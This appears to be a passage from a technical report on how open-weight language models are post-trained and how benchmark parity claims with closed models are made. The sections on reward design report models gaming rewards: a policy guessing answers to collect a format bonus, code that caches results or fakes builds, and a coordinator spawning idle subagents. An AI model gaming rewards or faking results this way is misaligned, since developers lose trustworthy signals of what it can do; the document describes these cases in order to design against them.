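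These single-attempt scores don't show whether agent training adds abilities or only makes an agent more reliable. On maths, Yue and colleagues had found that base models overtook their RLVR-trained versions when both got many attempts. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents instead stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. This held for three training algorithms and for tasks that included a navigation game and multi-turn coding. The result fits the argument that small gains at each step multiply over a long task. But the named models in these experiments have 4 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in most parity claims.

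### Recording what the agent did

Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of the tokens that the policy chose, so the training data must contain exactly those tokens. This is easy for a single answer, but an agent's attempt mixes the policy's output with tool results over many turns. The convenient way to handle this is to store the conversation as text and convert it back to tokens each turn.

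Chang and colleagues list three ways that converting the policy's text back into tokens can go wrong. First, the same text can split into tokens in more than one way. If the policy wrote "playlist" as "play" and "list", the conversion might produce a single token, and training would adjust the probability of a token the policy never produced. Second, reapplying the chat template to a longer conversation can change earlier turns. Third, some software repairs malformed tool calls, and if the repaired version enters the training data, the policy gets credit for a call it got wrong. Rufus-Air avoids all three problems by saving the original token IDs as the policy produces them.

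Changes to the conversation history can also cause problems after training. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), warns that the model can become highly unstable if a harness doesn't return all of its earlier thinking, because it was trained with that history intact. An outside tester who doesn't know this could easily underestimate the model.

Developers usually generate attempts with one program and train with another. In a mixture-of-experts model, the two programs can send the same token to different experts, even with identical weights and numerical precision. The training program then calculates a different probability for that token, as if the policy had changed. Rufus-Air uses Rollout Routing Replay, which records the experts chosen during each attempt and reuses them in training. Differences in numerical precision between the two programs can still make the probabilities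 differ.

### Sandboxes and failures that aren't the agent's fault

A coding agent needs files, installed software and running programs that persist from one call to the next, and it runs commands that nobody has checked. Rufus-Air therefore gives each coding attempt its own small virtual machine, which starts within seconds from a saved snapshot. Chang and colleagues say maintaining this service, which can run about 10,000 sandboxes at once, costs around $10,000 a month.

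Moonshot also chose virtual machines for Kimi K3. Containers are lighter, but they share the core of the host's operating system. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an analysis of Moonshot's technical report, describes aggressive agents crashing or freezing container-based systems. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes a system that runs tens of thousands of sandboxes at once.

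How much sandboxes slow down training depends on the setup. *NitroBox*, a proposal for faster sandboxes, cites studies in which creating, running and resetting containers took up a substantial part of the time for each attempt. In Kimi K3's training, by contrast, a sandbox could be idle for about 98% of its lifetime while the model generated text.

If the connection drops while a command is running, resending the command could repeat its effects, such as adding the same line to a file twice. Rufus-Air's software therefore resends a command only when it can establish that the command never started. Otherwise, the agent receives an error and has to recover.

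Some attempts fail before the agent has a fair chance, for example because the sandbox doesn't start or the tests time out. Suppose a group of 32 attempts at one task has 28 successes and four such failures. If the software gives the failures a reward of 0, the group's average is 0.875, and each failed attempt gets an advantage of about −2.6, against +0.4 for each success. Training would strongly discourage what the agent did in those four attempts, even though they may have been going well. The Amazon team marks these attempts as aborted and removes them before calculating advantages. In this example, only successes would remain, so the software would discard the whole group as uninformative.

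### Rewards that agents exploit

Rufus-Air's search stage originally gave a bonus reward for any answer in the required format, even a wrong one. The policy learned to guess without using its tools, because a guess always received the bonus, while a long search could run out of budget and receive no reward.

The Amazon team removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward. It also reduced the reward by up to half for malformed calls and set a penalty of 0.1 for using up the budget without answering. A policy that has memorized an answer could still run two irrelevant searches and collect the full reward. Chang and colleagues check for this by examining attempts.

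Moonshot designed Kimi K3's rewards on the assumption that the model would cheat, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. In one group of tasks, the model writes fast programs for graphics processors. The reward depends on correctness and speed, with penalties for shortcuts such as storing results for inputs the program has already seen or calculating with less precision. Web development projects receive no reward if they fail to build or if the model fakes the result. Scoring runs in a copy of the finished sandbox so that scoring can't alter the original.

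### Training a coordinator in Kimi K2.5

Moonshot's earlier report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes training a model to divide work among several agents. A coordinator creates subagents and assigns them parts of the task to carry out in parallel. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the policy. Training updates only the coordinator and treats the subagents' results like any other tool output. This avoids having to decide which subagent caused a wrong final answer.

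The coordinator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term measures success on the task. The first rewards creating subagents, because without it the coordinator tended to end up doing everything itself. But a coordinator can exploit that term by creating many subagents that do no useful work, so the middle term rewards subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end only success on the task counts.

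Moonshot also limits what it calls critical steps, which count only the longest-running subagent at each stage. Suppose the task is to research twelve companies, and each company takes ten steps. An agent working alone needs 120 steps. If the coordinator spends one step creating twelve subagents, one per company, the total is 11 critical steps. If it instead gives six companies to one subagent and one company to each of six others, the total is 61. Adding idle subagents doesn't reduce the total.

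On broad search tasks, this method was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. It also raised a score that combines accuracy and completeness from 72.8% to 79.0%. The limit applies to elapsed steps, not total work, so a group of agents may use much more computing than one agent. A parity claim that compares such a group with a single closed model should report the total computing on each side.

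### Scale and disclosure in Kimi K3

The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on attempts with up to a million tokens of context. Some attempts at that length take far longer than others, so training pauses generation once a set share has finished and resumes the rest in the next round. Their sandboxes have to pause as well. Saving a sandbox takes 133 milliseconds and resuming it takes 49, and a paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory. A resumed attempt contains text from both older and newer versions of the policy, so the training objective has to correct for the difference.

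Moonshot also trained K3 in varied harnesses. Its software can reproduce the company's own setup and those of two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. This variety should make the model less dependent on any one arrangement of prompts and tools. KAT-Coder-V2's developers also expanded their training in part by varying the harnesses.

Moonshot created more than 51 million sandboxes during K3's training and evaluation. Rufus-Air's general-agent stage was much smaller, with about 209,000 attempts, although Moonshot's total covers many more kinds of work. The *Kimi K3* report still places the model behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

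Outsiders can obtain some of what they need to repeat this training. Moonshot released K3's weights, and the sandbox software, AgentENV, is available under the MIT licence, as Open Source For You reports. But AgentENV's repository contains no reinforcement learning code. Rots (2026) says that *Kimi K3*, an independent implementation of the published design, cannot reproduce any of the model's benchmark scores because the proprietary training data and in-house evaluations aren't available. *Kimi K2.5* announces the release of the finished model, but repeating its coordinator training would also require the synthetic tasks and the earlier checkpoints that served as subagents.

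Rufus-Air is easier to follow because Chang and colleagues name the sources of their agent tasks and give the settings for each stage. But they modified AgentWorldModel's tasks, servers and verifiers in-house, and the search service they used in training is internal to Amazon. A team that used the public versions would train its agent in somewhat different environments, so a different score wouldn't by itself show that the recipe had failed.

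## Ordering and combining the stages

A developer who can train a model for reasoning, coding and tool use still has to combine these skills in one model. The simplest way is to train in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. Another is to train a separate expert for each skill from the same starting point, then merge the experts' weights or distill them into a single student. A third is to mix all the tasks in one reinforcement learning run, but the K2-Horizon and DeepSeek-V4 teams both decided against it.

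### Training in series

The eight stages of Rufus-Air go from basic skills to advanced ones, and from the rewards that are hardest to game to those that are easiest. Chang and colleagues therefore put reasoning and coding first and RLHF last, to limit the policy's exposure to a weak reward. Running a stage last doesn't shorten it, though, so the benefit is probably that later stages can't build on bad behavior learned from that reward.

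Instruction following is an exception, since an LLM judge supplies part of its reward. It still runs before the general-agent and coding-agent stages, whose rewards come entirely from programs. The team argues that instruction following is close to what the policy already does, which leaves little room to game the judge, and it saw no serious reward hacking. That argument fits single requests better than long conversations, where the policy scored only 31.1 on Multi-challenge before the stage. The judge's narrow questions may also have helped prevent reward hacking. For example, the judge checks whether a reply avoids recommending shellfish to a user who mentioned an allergy earlier, which is harder to game than a score for overall quality.

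Chang and colleagues say only that their full order worked and don't claim that it is the best one, but they did compare one part of it. Instruction-following training brought larger gains when it started from the reasoning-trained model than from the SFT model, especially on complex instructions. *K2-Horizon* reports a similar result in small models, where coding experts did better if they had first trained on maths.

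When stages are trained in series, each later stage changes the same weights and can undo earlier gains. The Amazon team acknowledges that its order does not protect against this. For each benchmark, the table compares Rufus-Air's score right after the stage that targeted it with the finished model's score.

| Benchmark | Targeted by | After that stage | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Reasoning | 73.5 | 75.6 |
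| IFBench | Instruction-following | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Multi-challenge | Instruction-following | 55.8 | 65.8 |
| MCP-Atlas | General agent | 42.8 | 45.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Coding agent | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Coding agent | 40.2 | 42.7 |
| BrowseComp | Search agent | 37.2 | 37.1 |
| Seal-0 | Search agent | 54.0 | 51.4 |

Four scores rose, and four fell by at most 2.6 points. The later stages therefore caused no large loss of earlier skills, and the 10-point rise on Multi-challenge suggests that some later stages helped. But the team didn't run every test after every stage, so a skill could have declined and recovered unnoticed. This may have happened on GPQA, since the score was 67.9 after the coding stage.

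### Merging the weights of separate experts

K2-Horizon, released in November 2026, is a family of six fully open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are active for each token. Its developers trained five experts from the same starting model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following. The instruction-following expert was also trained to admit when it doesn't know an answer.

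The team thought mixing the domains could let a skill learned in one immediately help in another. But it worried that uneven learning signals would improve some domains at the expense of others, and that a failure in one would spread. Separate experts were also easier to organise, because different groups could work on different clusters with their own settings. For example, the tool-use expert made 128 attempts at each of 16 tasks per batch, while the instruction-following expert made 8 attempts at each of 128 tasks.

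Merging combines five experts' changes to the same weights. A plain average would shrink any change that only one expert made to a fifth of its size. For most of the weights, the team used a rule called RAM, which averages each weight only over the experts that changed it. If one expert raised a weight by 0.010 and the others didn't change it, the merged weight rises by the full 0.010 instead of 0.002.

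Every token passes through the attention layers and a few shared parts of the network, so all five experts change those weights. To merge them, the K2-Horizon team used a method from *ISO* (2026), which had tested it on three experts built from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The method breaks each weight matrix into directions (singular vectors) and their strengths (singular values). It keeps the starting model's strengths and combines the experts' small rotations of the directions. This works only if reinforcement learning mostly rotates directions and barely changes strengths. The team found that keeping the original strengths lost a median of only 1.4% of each expert's update. The whole merge took a few minutes.

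The merged model still had gaps, such as unfamiliarity with some agent harnesses, so the team added a round of SFT on 330 billion tokens. The examples came mainly from two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. The team kept both failed and successful attempts for the first 280 billion tokens, then replayed only the correct ones for the last 50 billion.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Expert | Merged model | After SFT |
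|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 72.8 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 34.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| AA-Omniscience (avoiding made-up answers) | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 | 74.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 37.8 | – | 46.1 | 70.2 |

The merged model beat the search expert at searching and kept about two-thirds of the banking expert's gain. It also improved on Terminal-Bench, which had no expert. But the SFT round raised scores more than the experts and the merge combined on every benchmark in the table except BrowseComp.

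Some of the 24-point gain from SFT came from learning how to operate the Terminal-Bench harness, which gives the agent a live terminal that can hang. After the merge, 11.6% of attempts still got stuck in a loop of interrupt commands, and the harness rejected an average of 3.26 badly formatted replies per attempt. The SFT data included sessions from this harness in which the agent usually waited for a stalled terminal. After SFT, fewer than 1% of attempts got stuck in a loop, and rejected replies fell to an average of 0.11 per attempt.

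The family's 32-billion-parameter model went through the SFT stage without reinforcement learning and still scored 62.6 on Terminal-Bench. To measure how much the experts contributed to the released flagship, the team would have to run the same SFT on the starting model and compare the results.

### Distilling experts into one student

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them token by token. For requests x and answers y written by the student, the loss is

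$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_T(v\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

Here p_θ is the student, p_T is the teacher, and v runs over every token in the vocabulary. The inner sum is the reverse KL divergence, KL(p_θ ‖ p_T), at one position. It is large when the student assigns high probability to tokens that have low probability under the teacher.

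In the earlier problem of counting the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5, a student that has made the usual mistake has written 33 + 20 = 53. It would continue with "so" 80% of the time, on its way to giving 53 as the answer, and with "but" 20% of the time. Given the same text, the teacher assigns 10% to "so" and 90% to "but". The loss at this token is 0.8 log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36, and training shifts the student towards "but". This corrects the student at the point where it could still have reached the right answer, whereas GRPO would give every token of the wrong answer the same negative advantage.

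SFT trains the student on the teacher's text, whereas on-policy distillation trains it on its own. A good teacher rarely writes 53, so its text gives the student little practice in recovering from that mistake. SFT also minimises the forward divergence, KL(p_T ‖ p_θ), instead of the reverse KL used in on-policy distillation. Forward KL penalises the student for missing anything the teacher might write. If the teacher uses two methods equally often, a student that uses only one has a reverse KL of log 2, or 0.69. Under SFT, the loss grows without limit as the student's probability of using the other method approaches zero. On-policy distillation also requires the teacher's probabilities, so developers use it mainly with teachers whose weights they have.

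*A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared training on a teacher's text with on-policy distillation in maths, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. A 4-billion-parameter base model started at 57.7 on the MATH-500 problems. It scored 55.4 after training on the teacher's text and 79.1 after on-policy distillation. A smaller student also improved only with on-policy distillation, from 56.4 to 66.6. In that student, the 5% of tokens where student and teacher disagreed most accounted for 54% of the total update size. The researchers don't explain why the teacher's text failed to help. It did help in Rufus-Air's SFT stage, which used a much larger student and far more varied data.

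DeepSeek-V4 combines its specialists through on-policy distillation, replacing the mixed reinforcement learning used in the previous version. Each specialist goes through SFT and then GRPO. DeepSeek also trains separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different length penalties. For tasks that no program can check, the model being trained grades answers against a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers.

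A single student model then learns from more than ten of these specialists. Its loss is a weighted sum of the reverse KL to each specialist, which is meant to make the student follow the maths specialist on maths and the coding specialist on code.

A version of the loss that takes less computation uses only the token the student wrote. In the counting example, the score would be −2.08 whenever the student wrote "so" and +1.50 whenever it wrote "but". Over many attempts these scores average −1.36, which matches the full calculation with the sign reversed, but any single score can be far from that average. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this noise often makes training unstable, so DeepSeek compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Storing all of them for every teacher would take too much memory, so the software saves each teacher's last internal state and recalculates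 the probabilities when needed. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that the full probabilities may matter more when many specialists teach one student.

DeepSeek says this approach largely avoids the loss of performance often seen with merged weights or mixed reinforcement learning. K2-Horizon's merged model beat some of its own experts, so merging doesn't always cause this loss. The K2-Horizon team used both methods for its smallest model, first merging two experts and then refining the result with on-policy distillation from several teachers.

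### What distilled students lose

A student model can nearly match its teacher on the tasks it trained on and still get worse at others. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to turn Qwen3-8B into three maths specialists, then distilled each one into a fresh copy of the original model. On two easier benchmarks, the students reached 97.1% of their teachers' scores. On harder competition problems, the students scored an average of 8.6 points below the original model, and the teachers 11.4 points below it. Distilling several specialists into one student led to a loss of 11.2 points, compared with 15.7 for mixed reinforcement learning.

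The way the researchers grouped the benchmarks exaggerates these losses somewhat. They counted a benchmark as outside the training range if any specialist scored 97% or less of the original model's result on it, which partly guaranteed that the specialists would look worse on that group. A second experiment is more convincing because its teacher, Qwen3-32B, was generally better than the student on the hard problems. After distillation on narrow data, the student still scored 3.0 points lower on those problems than it had at the start.

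In one test, taking 10% of the training problems from a more varied maths collection solved the problem, and the student beat its starting score on all five benchmarks. This test counted an AIME problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, whereas the earlier tests averaged the attempts, so the size of the improvement isn't directly comparable.

Wang and colleagues also tested tasks that need two skills at once. One student model learned coding from one teacher model and long-document work from another, and it improved on all three tests of the separate skills. Its score on questions about long code, which need both skills, stayed at 44.0, while the two teachers scored 50.0 and 58.0. An open model built this way could match a closed model on a coding test and a long-document test but trail it on work that combines the two. However, most of these experiments used one small student,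 and large developers train on much broader data.

With several teachers, training can also favour one skill over another. Suppose maths answers average 10,000 tokens, replies to simple instructions average 500, and both kinds of task appear equally often. If every token counts the same, maths gets about 95% of the weight in training. *Open-MOPD* (2026) identifies unequal token counts as one of three causes of imbalance. The others are differences in the size of the teachers' scores and scores that become outdated when the student makes several updates from one batch. With all three corrected, the shortfall from combining three experts fell from 3.50 points to 0.31.

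How the teachers were trained may also matter. In *TRAIN4MERGE*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared teachers that had reached similar scores through SFT and through reinforcement learning. On a test of operating phone apps, the SFT teacher scored 22.8% and the reinforcement-learning teacher 23.4%, but their students scored 19.9% and 24.2%. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning changes a teacher's weights less, so the teacher stays closer to the student and is easier to follow. The gap between the students is only 15 successes in 351 attempts, and the researchers used the same test to pick each student's best version. Reinforcement learning also had smaller advantages on visual reasoning and on locating items on a screen.

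### What a same-base comparison isolates

K2-Horizon and DeepSeek-V4 have different base models, so their scores can't show whether merging or distillation works better. Rufus-Air can be compared with the official GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3, which share its base. The table also includes NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super, which the Amazon team tested too, but it has a different base.

| Benchmark | Rufus-Air | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Nemotron-3-Super |
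|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 76.9 | 33.6 | 29.3 | 68.6 |
| Tau2-Telecom (customer service) | 93.0 | 32.7 | 40.8 | 72.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 76.4 | 59.6 | 70.1 | 71.6 |
| AIME 26 | 86.7 | 86.5 | 82.6 | 86.0 |
| GPQA | 75.6 | 73.9 | 72.4 | 75.9 |
| Arena-Hard v2, Creative Writing | 53.0 | 60.3 | 45.4 | 61.5 |

Rufus-Air's 43-point lead over GLM-4.5-Air on IFBench must come from post-training. On AIME 26 and GPQA, the three models that share a base score within about four points of each other. Nemotron-3-Super gets almost the same results from a different base, so the shared base may not be the reason for the similar scores. Several good recipes may reach a similar level on these two tests at this model size.

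The comparison treats everything after the base model as one package, so it can't separate the effects of the training methods from those of the data, the teachers or the amount of computing. Rufus-Air's stage results help a little. Of its 43.3-point lead on IFBench, 24.2 points were present after SFT. The reasoning and coding stages added about 6 points, the instruction-following stage added about 14, and the later stages took away about 1. More than half of the lead therefore appeared in the stage that relies most on other models' answers. Even the instruction-following stage used a larger Qwen3 model to write constraints and the programs that check them.

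Rufus-Air also has the advantage of being newer. Its SFT mixture includes datasets published in 2026, while the other two post-trained versions date from 2025. The name of one dataset, AReaL-tau2-data, suggests that it contains practice material in the style of the Tau2 tests, where Rufus-Air has its largest lead. The Amazon team found no overlap with the test questions, but practice on similar tasks could still explain part of the 60-point gap. The team also ran the customer-service and coding-agent tests in the harnesses it had used to train Rufus-Air, which were new to the other models.

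Separating these influences requires experiments that change one thing at a time. The Amazon team did this when it ran its search stage with and without dividing by the standard deviation, but it did not try training separate experts and distilling them into one student. Its results are good evidence that this combination of data and serial training improves on two earlier ones. They can't show whether the same data would have produced a better model through merging or distillation.

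## The benchmarks behind parity claims

Developers usually support a parity claim with a table of benchmark scores. They choose which benchmarks and closed models to include, and often run many of the tests themselves. Each benchmark has its own scoring rule, so two benchmarks on the same subject can rank the same models differently.

### Eight families of test

The sample tasks below are invented, but they resemble tasks in the benchmarks beside them.

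| Family | Benchmarks | Sample task | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-answer maths and science | AIME, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam | Find the last three digits of 7²⁰²⁶. | The final answer matches the stored one (649) |
| Competitive programming | LiveCodeBench | Given the arrival and departure times of 200,000 trains, find the fewest platforms the station needs. | The program passes every hidden test |
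| Repository repair | SWE-bench Verified | A calendar library gives the wrong weekday for dates before 1970. Fix it. | Tests that exposed the fault now pass, and the others still do |
| Terminal and tool tasks | Terminal-Bench, Tau2, MCP-Atlas | Restore a web server's lost settings from a backup and restart it. | Usually, a script finds the system in the right final state |
| Web search | BrowseComp, Seal-0 | Name the 1930s bridge whose engineer once lost a parliamentary election and later wrote a book on bees. | The answer matches a reference |
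| Instruction following | IFEval, IFBench | Describe a thunderstorm in exactly four sentences without using the word "rain". | A program confirms that the answer meets each constraint |
| Judged open-ended answers | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | Write a toast for a colleague who is retiring early because of illness. | A language model prefers the answer to a fixed opponent's |
| Paid professional work | GDPval-AA, PRBench, Harvey LAB | Write a credit memo from a loan agreement and three years of accounts. | The work satisfies an expert's checklist, or a judge prefers it to another model's |

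Even short-answer tests are narrower and less accurate than they look. GPQA Diamond, the usual version of GPQA, is 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology, according to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026). Humanity's Last Exam is 41% maths. The paper also cites a July 2025 review by the research organisation FutureHouse, which found published evidence directly contradicting the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. A lead of a few points on those questions could easily come from errors in the answer key.

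Professional work is harder to score, and the scoring rule can change the result greatly. On one version of Harvey LAB, a set of legal tasks, the model card for *Kimi K3* reports 94.6 for K3 and 91.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, based on the share of checklist items that the work satisfied. *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), from Noeri, a company that specialises open models, reports 18.5% for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 on another version. That score is the share of tasks on which the work satisfied every item. If each task had 30 items and a model satisfied each one independently 94.6% of the time, it would satisfy every item on about 19% of tasks.

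### How the claims have changed

The overview table for Tülu 3, from late 2024, has twelve rows, mostly short questions and small programs, plus a chat test and a safety average but no agent tasks. The 70-billion-parameter model averages 76.2, against 69.6 for GPT-4o mini. Two tests, BIG-Bench Hard and DROP, account for about 70% of that lead, and without them it is 2.3 points. Lambert and colleagues had no usable BIG-Bench Hard score for GPT-4o mini, so they estimated one statistically from the other scores in the table. On DROP, a reading test, GPT-4o mini scored 36.3, about half the 70.2 of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The low score looks more like a formatting problem than a lack of ability.

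In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared DeepSeek's model with a stronger model, o1, which was OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. It claimed similar performance on reasoning tasks such as maths and code. R1's published scores were close to those of the best closed models, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). But RLVR is best suited to maths and code, so parity there is weak evidence of parity in skills that are harder to check.

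Six months later, *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao et al., 2025) limited its main figure to models answering without long reasoning, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash. K2 didn't reason at length either, so the comparison was fair, but it couldn't support a claim of parity with the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

In its July 2026 launch announcement for Kimi K3, Moonshot compares the model with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and concedes that it trails both overall. The table in *Kimi K3* has 35 rows: 8 on coding, 12 on agent and office work, 3 on reasoning and knowledge, and 12 on images. K3 has the highest score outright in seven rows. It beats Fable 5 in 12, ties in one and loses in 22. It beats GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 of the 34 rows that have scores for both, though by less than a point in five of them. Moonshot could accurately have announced that K3 beat Sol on most of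 its tests, but it acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the two closed models.

Five of the rows give very different verdicts on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.2 |
| MCP-Atlas | 84.2 | 84.7 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| DeepSWE (software work) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 46.2 |
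| SWE-Marathon (long software projects) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| OfficeQA Pro (questions about documents) | 63.3 | 69.9 | 63.2 | 41.4 |

GLM-5.2 is within three points of both closed models on the first two tests but trails both by more than 20 on the other three. A developer who published only the first two rows could have claimed near-parity for GLM-5.2 as easily as for K3. Parity is easiest to find on tests that can no longer separate strong models because they all score about the same.

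The K3 table has no Gemini column and no test of safety, instruction following or hallucination. The last omission matters because the testing company Artificial Analysis confirmed K3's strong performance but flagged a higher hallucination rate, The Decoder reports. The comparison also mixes harnesses, and some scores soon changed. Fable 5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is 84.6 in the announcement but 88.0 in the later model card, which cuts K3's lead from 3.7 points to 0.3.

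None of the twelve tests in Tülu 3's overview table appears in K3's. The models chosen for comparison also changed, from closed developers' cheaper models to their leading ones. This suggests that open developers have become more ambitious, but the two tables can't show how far the gap between open and closed models has narrowed.

Moonshot then made a stronger claim for its October model, K3.1 Pro. The company's own benchmarks put it roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3 (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026), so post-training probably accounts for most of the improvement. Moonshot had released the weights by November 5 (Europa Press, *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

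### Which benchmarks developers choose

Baack and colleagues studied how developers choose benchmarks, using 139 model releases from 2025 by eleven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They recorded every benchmark mentioned in the release announcements, counting minor variants of a test as one. They left out technical papers and model cards because they wanted to study what developers tell the public. Developers highlighted at least one benchmark in 112 of the releases, and named 231 benchmarks across them.

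Of those benchmarks, 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release and 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer. The most common, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, the tenth most common in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If developers chose independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time.

The 38.5% figure somewhat overstates the problem. It counts a benchmark that appeared only once as heavily as AIME 2025, which a reader is much more likely to encounter. The sample also includes models that generate images, audio or video, which need different tests than coding assistants do. Moonshot isn't among the eleven developers, so the study can't show whether Moonshot's choices are typical.

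LiveCodeBench, a coding test, was the most popular benchmark for open-weight models but ranked only fourteenth for closed ones. An open developer that wants to use it to support a parity claim may therefore find no official score for the closed model, and must run the test itself or rely on someone else's run. Only 53.7% of the releases that used LiveCodeBench presented it as a coding test, while others listed it under headings such as reasoning or agent skills.

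A developer can make its model appear to lead by choosing which benchmarks to report, even if every score is accurate. If two equally good models each come out slightly ahead on 20 of 40 tests, either developer can publish 12 results and show 12 wins. Developers also have good reasons to change tests, since old ones stop separating models and new skills need new ones. Readers of an announcement can't tell why a developer chose its tests, because they don't see the results left out.

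Some developers also report their models' scores on benchmarks they created wholly or partly themselves. Baack and colleagues found 36 such benchmarks. A developer's model doesn't always score highest on its own tests, as K3 came second on all three of Moonshot's in-house tests. None of the 231 benchmarks addressed bias, harm or safety, so a claim of overall parity based on these announcements would leave out safety.

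The Amazon team also chose its own benchmarks for Rufus-Air. The model beats the official GLM-4.5-Air on all but one of the benchmarks that Chang and colleagues report. The choice of benchmarks can't explain its very large lead on IFBench, but it could have made Rufus-Air look more consistently ahead than it would on tests chosen by someone else.

### Public voting and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, the best-known public voting leaderboard, lets anyone enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, so a model's score depends on the strength of its opponents as well as its share of wins. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of direct comparisons. Kimi K3 was the first open model to top the site's web-development leaderboard, with 1,678 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,634, according to Neurohive's *Kimi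 K3 Review*. This lead corresponds to a win rate of about 56%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score of the one they preferred. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic labs tested none.

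Choosing the best of several noisy scores produces an inflated one. If N versions have estimated scores β̂₁ to β̂_N, all centred on the same true skill, then for any single version k

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

To measure the noise, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points above its true level. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

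The Llama 4 episode also showed that a model's leaderboard score may come from a different version than the one released. In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick using the high Arena score of an experimental version tuned for conversation, but released the weights of a different one. Singh and colleagues note that the leaderboard did not guarantee that a ranked model matched the publicly available one. Anyone who took the ranking as evidence of parity with closed models was relying on votes for a model they couldn't download.

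Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of the study. It said any provider could test privately under a policy it had published in March 2024. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions adds only about 11 points once each has 3,000 votes, and that the effect disappears as new votes arrive. It also objected that the study's simulated gain of about 100 points depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ, and that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

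The objection to the simulation is fair, since the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. But the main criticism stands even when margins of error overlap, because a provider that picks the highest of many noisy scores benefits from that overlap. New votes correct the error, though often after the first ranking has made the news, and they don't remove the advantage of finding the version that voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps providers identify their best models, but voters may reward style or confidence as well as accuracy.

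Arena said it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the provider had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Meta had tested 27, so its score would have been marked provisional.

The two sides also disagreed about who benefits from the votes and requests the site collects. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models and 8.9% for 41 fully open ones. Arena put the share for open models at 40.9%, close to the study's 38.6% for the two open groups combined. Much of this dispute was therefore about which models count as open.

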